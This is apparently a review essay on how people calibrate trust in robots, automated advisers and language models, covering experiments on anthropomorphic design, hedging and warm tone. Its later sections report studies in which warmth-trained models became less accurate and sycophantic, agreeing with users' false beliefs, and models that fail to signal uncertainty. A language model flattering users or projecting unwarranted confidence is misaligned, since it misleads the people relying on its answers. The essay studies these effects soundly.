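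Computer models may eventually help researchers choose which situations to test. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) simulated teams of people and robots. Trust was highest, at 73.2, in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where only 33.4% of tasks succeeded. The simulated humans follow rules that Kalluri wrote, so this result is model output and not a finding about people.

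That result is open to doubt because failures damaged trust far too little in the simulated scenarios. Kalluri compared the model with a meta-analysis of human data, in which failures lowered trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raised it. In the simulated scenarios this ratio was between 0.07 and 0.55, which could explain why trust in a bad robot stayed so high. The meta-analysis also found that trust was more closely related to a robot's performance than to any other kind of factor, with a correlation of 0.60.

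### Reading about an AI teammate or practising with it

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for operators to get to know a machine before a mission. The participants were 60 university students and staff, nearly all of whom had regularly played video games at some point. Each flew a simulated aircraft alongside an AI agent that flew another. Each team played four rounds, with four minutes to identify targets and the weapons that protected some of them.

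Twenty people read a six-page document about how the agent made decisions and what it was good and bad at. Another 20 practised with it for one round, and the remaining 20 learned only how to give it commands. The agent followed the same fixed rules for everyone, so any difference in how people used it came from what they knew or believed.

Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range, and the agent's aircraft could withstand more damage than the human's. People who had read about the agent or practised with it were more likely to send it to identify weapons. People without this preparation began to do the same in later rounds. Preparation therefore helped people match their reliance to the agent's abilities sooner, at least for this task.

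Reading did not improve players' scores. The groups averaged 1,287 points after reading, 1,295 after practice and 1,275 with neither. The readers had correctly learned that the agent was better suited to dangerous work, and many left all of it to the agent. This kept their own aircraft safe and typically earned about 1,300 points. But the agent could not identify every weapon alone before time ran out, so these players missed a large bonus for finishing early.

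Reading and practice also had different effects on how much freedom people gave the agent. Those who had practised used its automatic mode more, especially in the first two rounds, and eight of them said it worked well, compared with only two people in the other groups. Six people who had not practised avoided automatic mode because they didn't understand it and were unwilling to experiment during a mission. The readers gave the agent more direct orders, even though they had read how the automatic mode worked.

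How closely people controlled the agent made no significant difference to their results, so the scores don't support the idea that practice corrected undertrust. The exception was seven people who gave the agent so many orders that they neglected their own aircraft. They often took heavy damage, and some failed the round. Whatever they thought of the agent, they would probably have done better to leave it alone more often.

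General knowledge of AI did not reliably help people understand this agent. Among people who had read about it or practised with it, those with experience of AI or machine learning averaged 1.45 out of 3 on a quiz about its behaviour, compared with 2.11 for those without. Bowers and colleagues suspect that the experienced people assumed it worked like other systems they knew. The trend was weak, and it reversed among people who had neither read about the agent nor practised with it. General knowledge of AI may help people who have no information about a specific agent, but it can interfere once they have something more precise to learn.

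Bowers and colleagues also asked all three groups how far they trusted the agent's competence and reliability, but they do not compare the groups' answers. That comparison would be valuable because the agent was the same for everyone. If those who had practised trusted it more than those who had read about it, the cause would have to be how they got to know it.

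## Experiments with human-like robots and software agents

Bowers and colleagues changed how people used an AI agent by telling them how it worked. A name, a face or a voice may also change how people use a machine, even though these features don't show how well it works. Anthropomorphism means seeing human traits in a machine, as some soldiers do with their bomb-disposal robots, or designing a machine to display them. If a human-like design raises trust in a machine without changing its reliability, well-calibrated operators will overtrust it, while the trust of those who trusted it too little will better match its reliability. Researchers can't distinguish these two effects unless they vary the machine's reliability or compare people's trust with its known performance, and many experiments do neither.

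### A car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. The second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features and what was about to happen. The third had the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris and presented as female, and a recorded human voice gave the explanations.

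Participants drove for about six minutes and answered questions about their trust in the car. During a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the car. The researchers recorded participants' heart rates, and 42 students watched videos of the crash and rated how startled each driver looked. The first three rows of the table are standardised scores, with zero as the average for the whole experiment.

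| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car called Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from the questionnaire | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the crash | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

People trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.48) on a measure that combined the questionnaire with calmness. Most of this gap came from the crash, where the difference in calmness was 0.68. On the questionnaire alone, Iris's advantage was about 0.3, which could be chance (p = .14). With about 33 people in each group, the experiment had only about a 22% chance of detecting a difference that small.

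Calmness in a crash is an odd measure of trust, because a pleasant voice might relax people whatever they think of the car's driving. The measure's two parts, heart rate and startle, were also only weakly correlated (r = .28). The measure closest to reliance was how long people looked away from the road. Iris made no difference to that, though hardly anyone looked away for long.

The experiment did not vary reliability. Both self-driving cars worked the same way and had the same crash, which the experiment's design made almost unavoidable. If the two groups really trusted the same car by different amounts, they can't both have been well calibrated, but the results don't show which group's trust was closer to the car's actual reliability.

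People also blamed Iris and its makers less than they blamed the nameless car and its makers. This was fair, because the other driver had caused the crash. But if people were just as forgiving when a human-like machine made a mistake of its own, they would learn less from its failures. Waytz and colleagues did not test a crash that the car could have avoided. General Motors, which paid for part of the research, has an interest in cars that people trust.

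### How large the effect is

*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) reports the results of a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies, published between 1996 and 2005, of automation with human-like faces. Having a face accounted for about 2% of the variation both in what people said about the automation and in behavioural measures such as task performance. A randomly chosen person whose machine had a face would be more trusting than one whose machine had none about 58% of the time. More realistic faces raised stated trust very slightly and did not affect behaviour. Yee and colleagues worried that even these small effects might come from participants trying to give the answers the researchers wanted.

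The faces in those studies probably look crude now, but newer experiments have not found a consistent effect either. Carter and colleagues describe a medical app that younger people, but not older people, trusted and relied on more when it showed a photograph of a young female doctor. Human-like features made no difference to how people used a simulated bomb-disposal robot, a drone that searched for potholes or an industrial robot. They lowered trust in two other experiments, one with a computer tutor and one with an industrial robot whose face people found distracting. The National Academies committee calls the effects of anthropomorphism "highly variable and sometimes inappropriate".

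A robot's performance seems to matter more for trust than its face does. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports that a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between performance and trust. That is about 12% of the variation in trust, six times as much as for faces. The comparison is rough because it depends on how widely researchers varied performance and faces. For example, a robot that fails half the time will lower trust more than one that fails one time in twenty.

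*Brains or Beauty* (2017) describes an experiment in which people looked for answers to questions with the help of virtual agents that varied in reliability and attractiveness. Attractiveness affected people's ratings of the agents' trustworthiness, and even of their accuracy, more than reliability did. People's behaviour showed trust only when a reliable agent was also attractive, so they probably used the plain but reliable agents less than they should have. This is some of the most direct evidence that appearance can distort judgements of reliability. But attractiveness isn't the same as human-likeness, and the result could reverse if the agents differed more in reliability.

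In video studies reported in *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a doctoral thesis from Lund University, people by contrast seemed more likely to base trust on an agent's performance than on human-like looks or behaviour. They also thought the agents had much the same kind of mind however human the agents looked. That fits poorly with Waytz and colleagues' explanation that people trusted Iris more because they thought it had more of a mind. Perhaps people respond differently when they are in the car than when they watch a video.

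A robot's appearance may change how people feel about it without changing what they believe. *Do not fear your robot overlords* describes two experiments in which people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot that looked human, mechanical or somewhere in between. The robot's appearance made no difference to how far the statement misled people, even when the researchers drew attention to trust. Every statement was misleading, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people would have distinguished a reliable robot witness from an unreliable one.

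### Advisers that get worse

A machine's looks might have little effect on trust at first but change how people react when it fails. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) tested this in three experiments with a computer, avatar or human adviser whose reliability declined. Trust fell more slowly when the adviser was more human-like, an effect they call trust resilience.

Resilient trust is an advantage when a run of errors is only bad luck. An adviser that is right 90% of the time will make at least three errors in ten tasks about 7% of the time, so over ten such sets an operator has roughly an even chance of seeing this at least once. Exactly three errors in ten only double the odds that the adviser's accuracy has dropped to 50%, so an operator who lost all confidence would be overreacting. Five errors in ten multiply those odds by about 165, and neither figure depends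 on whether the adviser has a human face. If trust hardly changes after five errors, the operator is overtrusting the adviser.

De Visser and colleagues' advisers did become less accurate, so a slower fall in trust was not simply patience with bad luck. Gall and Stanton (2024) report in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* that people also trusted the human-like advisers less to begin with. Together, these findings suggest that trust in a human-like adviser depended less on its record. People would have trusted it too little while it was accurate and too much after it declined. They may have expected a computer to be perfect, and so been more shocked by its errors.

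*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), a later replication, found little sign of resilience. Sixty people worked through 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed the meaning, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. The agent was a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then 0%. Trust declined differently for different agents, but human-likeness did not clearly reduce the decline for any of them. If the words were evenly divided, each participant saw only six recommendations from each agent at each level of accuracy, so modest differences would have been hard to detect.

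In *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots*, Law, Følstad and van As (2022) varied how human a customer-service chatbot seemed and whether the conversation broke down. Their results give another reason for doubt, because they did not support an effect of human-likeness on trust. People who lost trust in a chatbot after a breakdown did not carry that loss over to the next task. Law and colleagues count this as resilience, but people showed it whether or not the chatbot seemed human. It could also be good calibration, if the breakdown was a poor predictor of how the chatbot would do on the next task.

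In a 2026 online experiment, people trusted an error-free "digital human", an AI agent designed to seem very human, more than a simple point-and-click interface, but errors damaged trust in the digital human significantly more than trust in the interface. The larger drop is not necessarily an overreaction, since people who start with unrealistic expectations have more trust to lose.

### A voice that rises when it is unsure

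Human speech can also carry information about reliability. When a colleague says "it's a warship?" with a rising tone, the listener knows to check. Carter and colleagues tested whether a machine could use the same signal, and measured calibration directly.

Ninety-eight students (93 of them included in the analysis) viewed 96 images of ships through a simulated submarine periscope and had to say whether each was a warship or a merchant vessel and which way it was heading. A system called SAM gave advice, which they could accept or replace with their own answer. SAM was right half the time overall, with an accuracy of 100% in clear weather, 50% in haze and zero in fog. The researchers warned all participants that it performed poorly in low visibility. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

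Some students saw SAM as a humanoid robot and others as a camera lens. SAM's voice was flat for one group. For another, it rose and fell at random. For the third group, it fell when the advice was right and rose on whichever part was wrong. This group had learned what the tones meant and practised telling them apart.

The main measure was *d′*, which describes how well people separate good advice from bad:

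*d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)*

Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often scores zero. A score of 2.06 could mean accepting 85% of the right advice and 15% of the wrong, and a score of 4.54 could mean 99% and 1%.

| SAM's voice | Trust rating | Confidence in accepted advice (out of 7) | *d′* |
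|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4.55 | 4.99 | 2.06 |
| Rose and fell at random | 4.90 | 4.97 | 2.16 |
| Rose when the advice was wrong | 5.39 | 5.79 | 4.54 |

People thought both varied voices sounded more human than the flat one, but only the informative one improved calibration. Students who heard it also got better at using SAM's advice during the experiment, while those who heard random tones did not. Trust ratings rose along with calibration even though SAM was no more accurate. That makes some sense, because a system that is wrong half the time is much more useful if its user can tell when it is wrong.

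Making SAM look like a robot rather than a camera lens made no difference to trust or calibration. This result is of limited use because students who saw the robot did not rate SAM as more human-like than students who saw the lens did. Carter and colleagues also showed both pictures to 17 other people, who did see a difference. Each student had seen only one version and may have paid more attention to the voice.

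The rising tone was also an unrealistically good signal, since it appeared every time SAM was wrong and never when it was right. A system that could detect its own errors this well could avoid many of them. There were only two types of ship, so SAM could have said "merchant" whenever it detected that "warship" was wrong. A real system would signal its errors less accurately. If its voice rose for 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, and half its answers were right, a rising tone would mean a 70% chance of an error. The tone would still be useful, but an operator who had learned to treat a falling tone as a guarantee would accept many wrong answers.

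The students could have predicted all of SAM's errors from the picture, without the voice. SAM was right about 67% of near ships and 33% of far ones, so given its accuracy in clear weather and fog, it must have been right about every near ship in haze and wrong about every far one. Students who heard the flat voice don't seem to have worked this out. Someone who accepted all of SAM's advice in clear weather, half in haze and none in fog would score about 1.9, close to what those students scored.

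Carter and colleagues did not compare the voice with a less human signal that gave the same information, such as a red light. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a voice to calibrate their trust, but not that they need one to do so.

### Artificial teammates with military rank

Gall and Stanton looked for category-based trust in machines. They expected people to trust a human-like agent more if it had a high rank, as soldiers might trust a superior officer, but to ignore the rank of a machine-like agent. Thirty-one members of the public guided simulated aircraft past enemy fire while an AI teammate recommended routes. Before each mission, participants, who held two stars themselves, saw a picture of the teammate in army green with one, two or three stars. The human-like teammates also greeted them aloud, while the machine-like ones were silent. Every teammate had a 10% false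 positive rate and a 10% false negative rate.

Participants accepted more recommendations from the human-like teammates. On easy missions with passengers and a three-star teammate, the statistical model's estimated acceptance rate was about 31% for a human-like teammate and 23% for a machine-like one. Participants could not see the teammate's picture while making these decisions, so a greeting and a brief look at a face were apparently enough to raise acceptance. An earlier experiment with the same simulation found no significant effect of human-likeness.

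Reliability was constant, so the difference in acceptance was not a response to the teammates' accuracy. But participants did not necessarily overtrust the human-like teammates. They accepted only 1,688 of 8,195 recommendations (about 21%) from teammates that made few errors. If most of the other recommendations were also good, participants relied too little on all the teammates, and the human-like design brought their reliance closer to the level that the teammates' accuracy justified. However, Gall and Stanton counted ignored recommendations as a lack of trust, and participants may have ignored many because they were busy. The analysis also seems to treat the 8,195 decisions as independent, although only 31 people made them, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

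Rank had the opposite effect to the one Gall and Stanton expected. People were more likely to follow a one-star teammate than a three-star one, whether it looked human or not. A few said they favoured the higher rank, including one who "felt like 3 stars and human attributes" meant better judgement. However, the stars may not have meant much to participants, who gave all the ranks almost the same score when asked whether each teammate was a leader or a follower. People who have never served might not care about a star on a cartoon shirt, but soldiers have spent years learning to care about rank and could respond differently.

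### Following a robot out of a building

The best-known evidence that people overtrust robots comes from a staged fire alarm. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had volunteers follow a robot to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side and was controlled by a hidden researcher. For some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before it found the right one. Once the volunteers were inside with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway they had come through and set off an alarm.

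All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot's directions, including the 13 who had just seen it navigate badly, so the robot's performance had no visible effect on what people did. Thirteen is a small sample, but the result rules out, with 95% confidence, a compliance rate below about 79% among similar people. The experiment did not vary how human the robot looked, so it concerns obedience to a robot more than anthropomorphism.

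Robinette and colleagues got different results in a computer simulation. They recruited people online to find their way out of two virtual mazes, and participants chose before each maze whether to use a robot guide. In one version, 106 people could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. In the other, 129 people imagined an emergency that they would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds. Some robots went straight to the exit, while others took a long route or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. For people who used a robot in the first maze, the table shows their choices and answers for the second.

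| Version and robot | Used the robot again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, good robot | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus, bad robot | 70% | 40% |
| Emergency, good robot | 97% | 90% |
| Emergency, bad robot | about 50% | about 35% |

One failure cut trust by more than half in both versions, but it cut use much more in the imagined emergency. Many people playing for the bonus used a robot they said they didn't trust. Of the 42 who went back to a bad robot, 15 gave curiosity as the reason, and only about half of all participants in the bonus version said money was their main motive. Counting these choices as trust would therefore have been wrong in many cases.

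In the emergency version, participants had good reason to stop following the robot after one failure. They had learned that about half of people survived without a robot. If half the robots got people out 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a robot that failed once would have only a 10% chance of being one of the good ones, and someone who followed it again would have an 18% chance of surviving. Each robot behaved the same way in both mazes, so the participants who went alone had judged it correctly.

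If people in the real building had been as likely to abandon a robot that had performed badly as people in the virtual emergency were, the chance of all 13 following it would have been about 1 in 8,000. Something other than the robot's record must explain why the two groups behaved differently.

Volunteers may have trusted the people responsible for the robot. They were in a university building, at an experiment that somebody had presumably approved, with a robot labeled with an official job. They could sensibly assume that nobody would put a robot there if it led people into a fire, and they were in fact safe. In the mazes, people had little to judge the robot by except what it had just done, but even there one participant wrote that they did not trust the robot but did trust its programmers.

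If volunteers were really trusting the experimenters, they should have stopped following the robot when an experimenter said it had broken down. TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots* reports that the researchers tried this with several of the 42 volunteers, and that some followed the robot anyway. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, although only a few people can have been in this group, and they may have thought that someone had since fixed the robot.

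They may also have felt they had no other choice. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, warn that an observer can mistake a decision for a sign of trust when the person saw no alternative or felt social pressure. Smoke filled the way the volunteers had come in, and a robot labelled as an emergency guide was offering directions. Following it might have seemed better than standing still, even to someone who expected it to be wrong half the time.

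The robot's physical presence could matter too, perhaps because a machine standing nearby is harder to ignore. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction over video. In another experiment, by Salem and colleagues, people carried out a robot's odd request even after it had made errors. But neither experiment put people in apparent danger, and participants risked little by throwing away someone else's books.

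A better test would give every volunteer the same bad tour and then vary only who they are told is responsible for the robot. Half could learn that the building's safety staff had approved it, and half that a company had left it there as a trial. If fewer people in the second group followed it, much of the trust must have been in the institution. Volunteers could also estimate, before the alarm, how likely the robot was to find an exit.

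Soldiers might likewise follow a machine because the army issued it. But an operator can usually override a system, while an evacuee can only follow the robot or walk away.

What a guide robot says can also affect whether people follow it. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated an evacuation in which a robot pointed one way and an animated crowd went another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it gave an explanation. In another simulated evacuation, with 319 people, a robot could repair trust after a mistake with an apology, a promise to do better or an additional reason to trust it. Each worked when the robot next asked people to follow it, but not straight after the mistake. A good reason, such as a blocked exit, can help people judge whether the robot is right this time, but an apology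 doesn't help with that unless someone has also fixed the fault.

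## Language models that sound warm, confident or human

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Users usually see only that text, and they may judge it as they would a colleague's answer, by how sure, fluent and friendly it sounds. These signs are somewhat informative in a colleague, because people who don't know an answer often hesitate. But developers can change how a language model sounds without making its answers more accurate. A one-line instruction can make it begin every answer with "I am sure" or a kind word, whether or not the answer is right. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the style they want.

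### Explanations that sound surer than the model

When a language model chooses among four possible answers, it gives each a probability, and the chosen answer's probability predicts fairly well whether that answer is right. Users rarely see these probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared them with what people believed. In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's answers and explanations, then estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions came from a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge and from a trivia set.

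The table shows how well each forecast separated right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right answer got a higher forecast than every wrong one.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

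Steyvers and colleagues also measured calibration. They sorted the answers into bands by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

*calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in band) × |average confidence − share correct|*

People's calibration error was much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because people overestimated how many of the models' answers were right. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's error was about 29 percentage points, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

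The choice of questions may explain some of this overtrust. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 50%. Someone used to a chatbot that handles everyday questions well could reasonably have expected higher accuracy. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

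In a second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. People believed explanations most when they said "I am sure", less when they said "I am somewhat sure", and least when they said "I am not sure". They also believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of about nine words. The extra words did not help them spot errors. Their estimates scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

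### Saying "I'm not sure"

Because people respond so strongly to expressions of doubt, a model could improve their calibration by expressing doubt at the right times. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by reanalyzing only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better calibrated for all three models and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they never used a model that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. If they had, they might have learned to use its hedges even better.

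Better calibration did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who has a better source, such as a manual or a knowledgeable colleague.

Even imperfect hedging could save a lot of work for an operator who can check answers against a more reliable source than the model. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and expresses doubt about 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. An operator who checks only the doubtful answers will check 20% of all answers and find 60% of the errors. If the model expressed doubt about everything, its hedges would lower trust without helping the operator choose which answers to check.

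*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty, which could lead people to rely too much on wrong answers. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an experiment with a search engine based on a language model, in which first-person expressions of uncertainty lowered both users' intention to trust the system and their agreement with its answers. This lower agreement improves reliance only if the answers people reject are mostly wrong.

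First-person doubt may also make a model seem more human. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review that compares animals with AI, phrases such as "I might be wrong" make people more likely to think a model is conscious. If that belief made people trust the model, an honest hedge could partly undo the caution it was meant to encourage.

### Seeing a mind in the model

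Waytz and colleagues thought people trusted the car called Iris because it seemed to have more of a mind. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested whether people who see a mind in ChatGPT take more of its advice. In the study, 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. They also rated how capable ChatGPT was of consciousness and 20 other mental states.

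Most participants (57%) thought ChatGPT might be at least slightly conscious, but they were no more likely to take its advice. The correlation between attributing consciousness and taking advice was −0.10, with strong statistical evidence against a positive link. People who credited ChatGPT with intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, took more advice, while those who credited it with feelings, such as happiness and fear, took slightly less.

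People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said on a questionnaire that they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25), but their decisions did not support the idea that seeing a mind produces trust. These are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if a developer made a model seem more conscious. Feelings might also matter more when people want advice about a friendship than when they want to know the population of Colombia.

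In this experiment, participants relied on "ChatGPT" because it seemed intelligent, but their reliance did not track the accuracy of its advice. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, and it was right 62% of the time. Participants were right 63% of the time on their own, so when they and "ChatGPT" disagreed, each was right in about half the cases. Participants changed their answer in 58% of disagreements, but this barely improved their accuracy. Those who happened to get better advice did not rate ChatGPT as more intelligent or follow it more often. However, nobody told participants which answers were correct, so they had little chance to learn how good the advice was.

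### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that a friendly tone may make a language model less accurate. They collected 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and used GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in a warmer style. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they instructed GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail while adding empathy and reassurance, as if writing to a trusted friend.

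Ibrahim and colleagues then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Mistral Small, Qwen, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. After the warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

They also added personal remarks to the questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

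| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with users who were wrong, a behavior known as sycophancy. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

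Public accounts make the loss of accuracy sound larger than it was on average. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that training for warmth made chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", and the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points. The average loss on plain questions was 7.4 points, which is still a lot for models that had made few errors. Across the four tasks, error rates rose by an average of 60% relative to their starting levels.

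After the training, all but the smallest of the models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those tests could release a friendlier version without noticing that it gave worse medical answers. Operators who knew the earlier version by experience or reputation would then trust the new one too much.

### Whether warmth is to blame

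Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the errors might have come from the training rather than the warm tone. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the original models or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to increase errors, though less consistently.

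Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) used a different comparison and reached a different conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained each of three small models twice, once with the original replies and once with warm versions, using about ten times as many conversations from the same collection. The table gives the average change in accuracy on the three tests that both teams scored in a similar way (trivia, common misconceptions and medical questions).

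| Model | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

On average, the original replies did slightly more damage than the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the long, casual conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

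Both teams could be right about the models they trained. Ibrahim and colleagues tested cold training only on larger models, with much less data, so their models may have avoided the damage that Shi and colleagues saw. The comparisons also differed, because a cold rewrite removes friendliness that ChatGPT's original replies may have contained.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the idea that tone matters. They trained two versions of each of the same three models on examples that resembled the tests. One version's examples were all warm, while the other's used whatever tone suited the task, such as a direct tone for mathematics and a firm one for users with mistaken opinions. Accuracy on most tests changed little. But on a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, the always-warm version scored 7 to 29 points lower than the other, depending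 on the model.

A model can therefore be warm without being less accurate, but making it warm in every situation is risky. Even models that weren't specifically trained to be warm may be too agreeable. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites a study in which 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did.

### Whether warmth invites trust

Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether people trusted the warm models more. But an operator whose trust matched the original model's accuracy would overtrust the warm version even if that trust stayed the same, because the warm version is less accurate. If the friendlier tone also raised the operator's expectations, the gap between trust and accuracy would widen.

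Experiments have had mixed results on whether a friendly tone raises trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemini 2.0 to show different levels of warmth and competence. Among the 58 people who talked to these versions, raising warmth from its lowest to its highest level increased trust by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, and doing the same for competence increased it by 2.3. Warmth, but not competence, made the chatbot seem more human. Because the researchers set competence with a prompt, people may have responded to better answers or to answers that merely sounded more capable.

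Yazan and colleagues found no effect of warmth on trust in GPT-5.4, a much newer model. They asked 407 people in Britain whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier. An assistant then argued against the experts, either neutrally or with greetings, praise and emojis. The warm tone didn't change people's final decisions either, and on its own it made the assistant slightly less persuasive. People already rated the neutral assistant as fairly warm, so the praise and emojis may have added little warmth.

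The assistant influenced decisions in every version. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Neither approving nor rejecting it was objectively right, so this isn't evidence of overtrust. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it, so trust ratings would again have been a poor guide to reliance.

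The largest experiment, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), tested human-like design more broadly. In it, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with versions of GPT-4o. The most human-like version had a name, informal language, varied response times and a warm, sociable manner. People found it more human than the plainest version, but did not think it more competent or intelligent. They also entrusted it with about the same number of points in a game with real incentives, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but small differences.

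Results varied by country. Human-like design raised stated trust in Brazil, while one version lowered it in Japan, but these results are tentative because each version had only about 100 people per country. The game measured whether people expected the chatbot to treat them fairly, not whether they expected its answers to be right. Everyone chatted in text about everyday subjects such as food. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think a voice might have a stronger effect, but neither they nor Yazan and colleagues tested one. In the submarine experiment by Carter and colleagues, a more human-sounding voice improved calibration only when its tone showed which answers were wrong.

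Tailoring the content of advice seems to matter more than tailoring its style. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three similar stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. Matching the AI's style to a person's personality made no detectable difference. When the AI related its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, the share who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35% to 59%, though its recommendation and evidence were the same. These people did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or correct.

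### The case for a personable manner

Developers have good reasons to make a model pleasant to talk to. People may explain a problem more fully to a friendly system, understand its answers better and feel freer to question them. An operator who would be embarrassed to ask a superior officer to repeat an explanation might ask a chatbot repeatedly. If those extra questions exposed mistakes, friendliness would help the operator's trust match the model's reliability, even if it also raised that trust.

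A warm or human-like manner could plausibly help with conversation and comfort and raise trust, but none of the results here shows that it helped people catch more errors. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, people chatting about food sent the most human-like chatbot more messages than the plainest one, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but this doesn't show that they would challenge a doubtful answer. In most of Shi and colleagues' tests, warm training improved answers to mental health questions, as judged by another language model. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that people's trust in automation rose after they used a chatbot whose personality they could adjust.

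Questioning a model is less useful when its answers depend on what the questioner seems to believe. Suppose an operator is right 70% of the time and asks a model to confirm each conclusion. If the model agrees with 95% of the right conclusions and 30% of the wrong ones, the operator is right 88% of the time when the model agrees. If warmth makes the model agree with 41% of the wrong ones, that figure falls to 84%. If the model always agreed, the figure would stay at 70%, although the operator might feel much more certain. An operator can partly avoid this problem by asking an open question before revealing an opinion.

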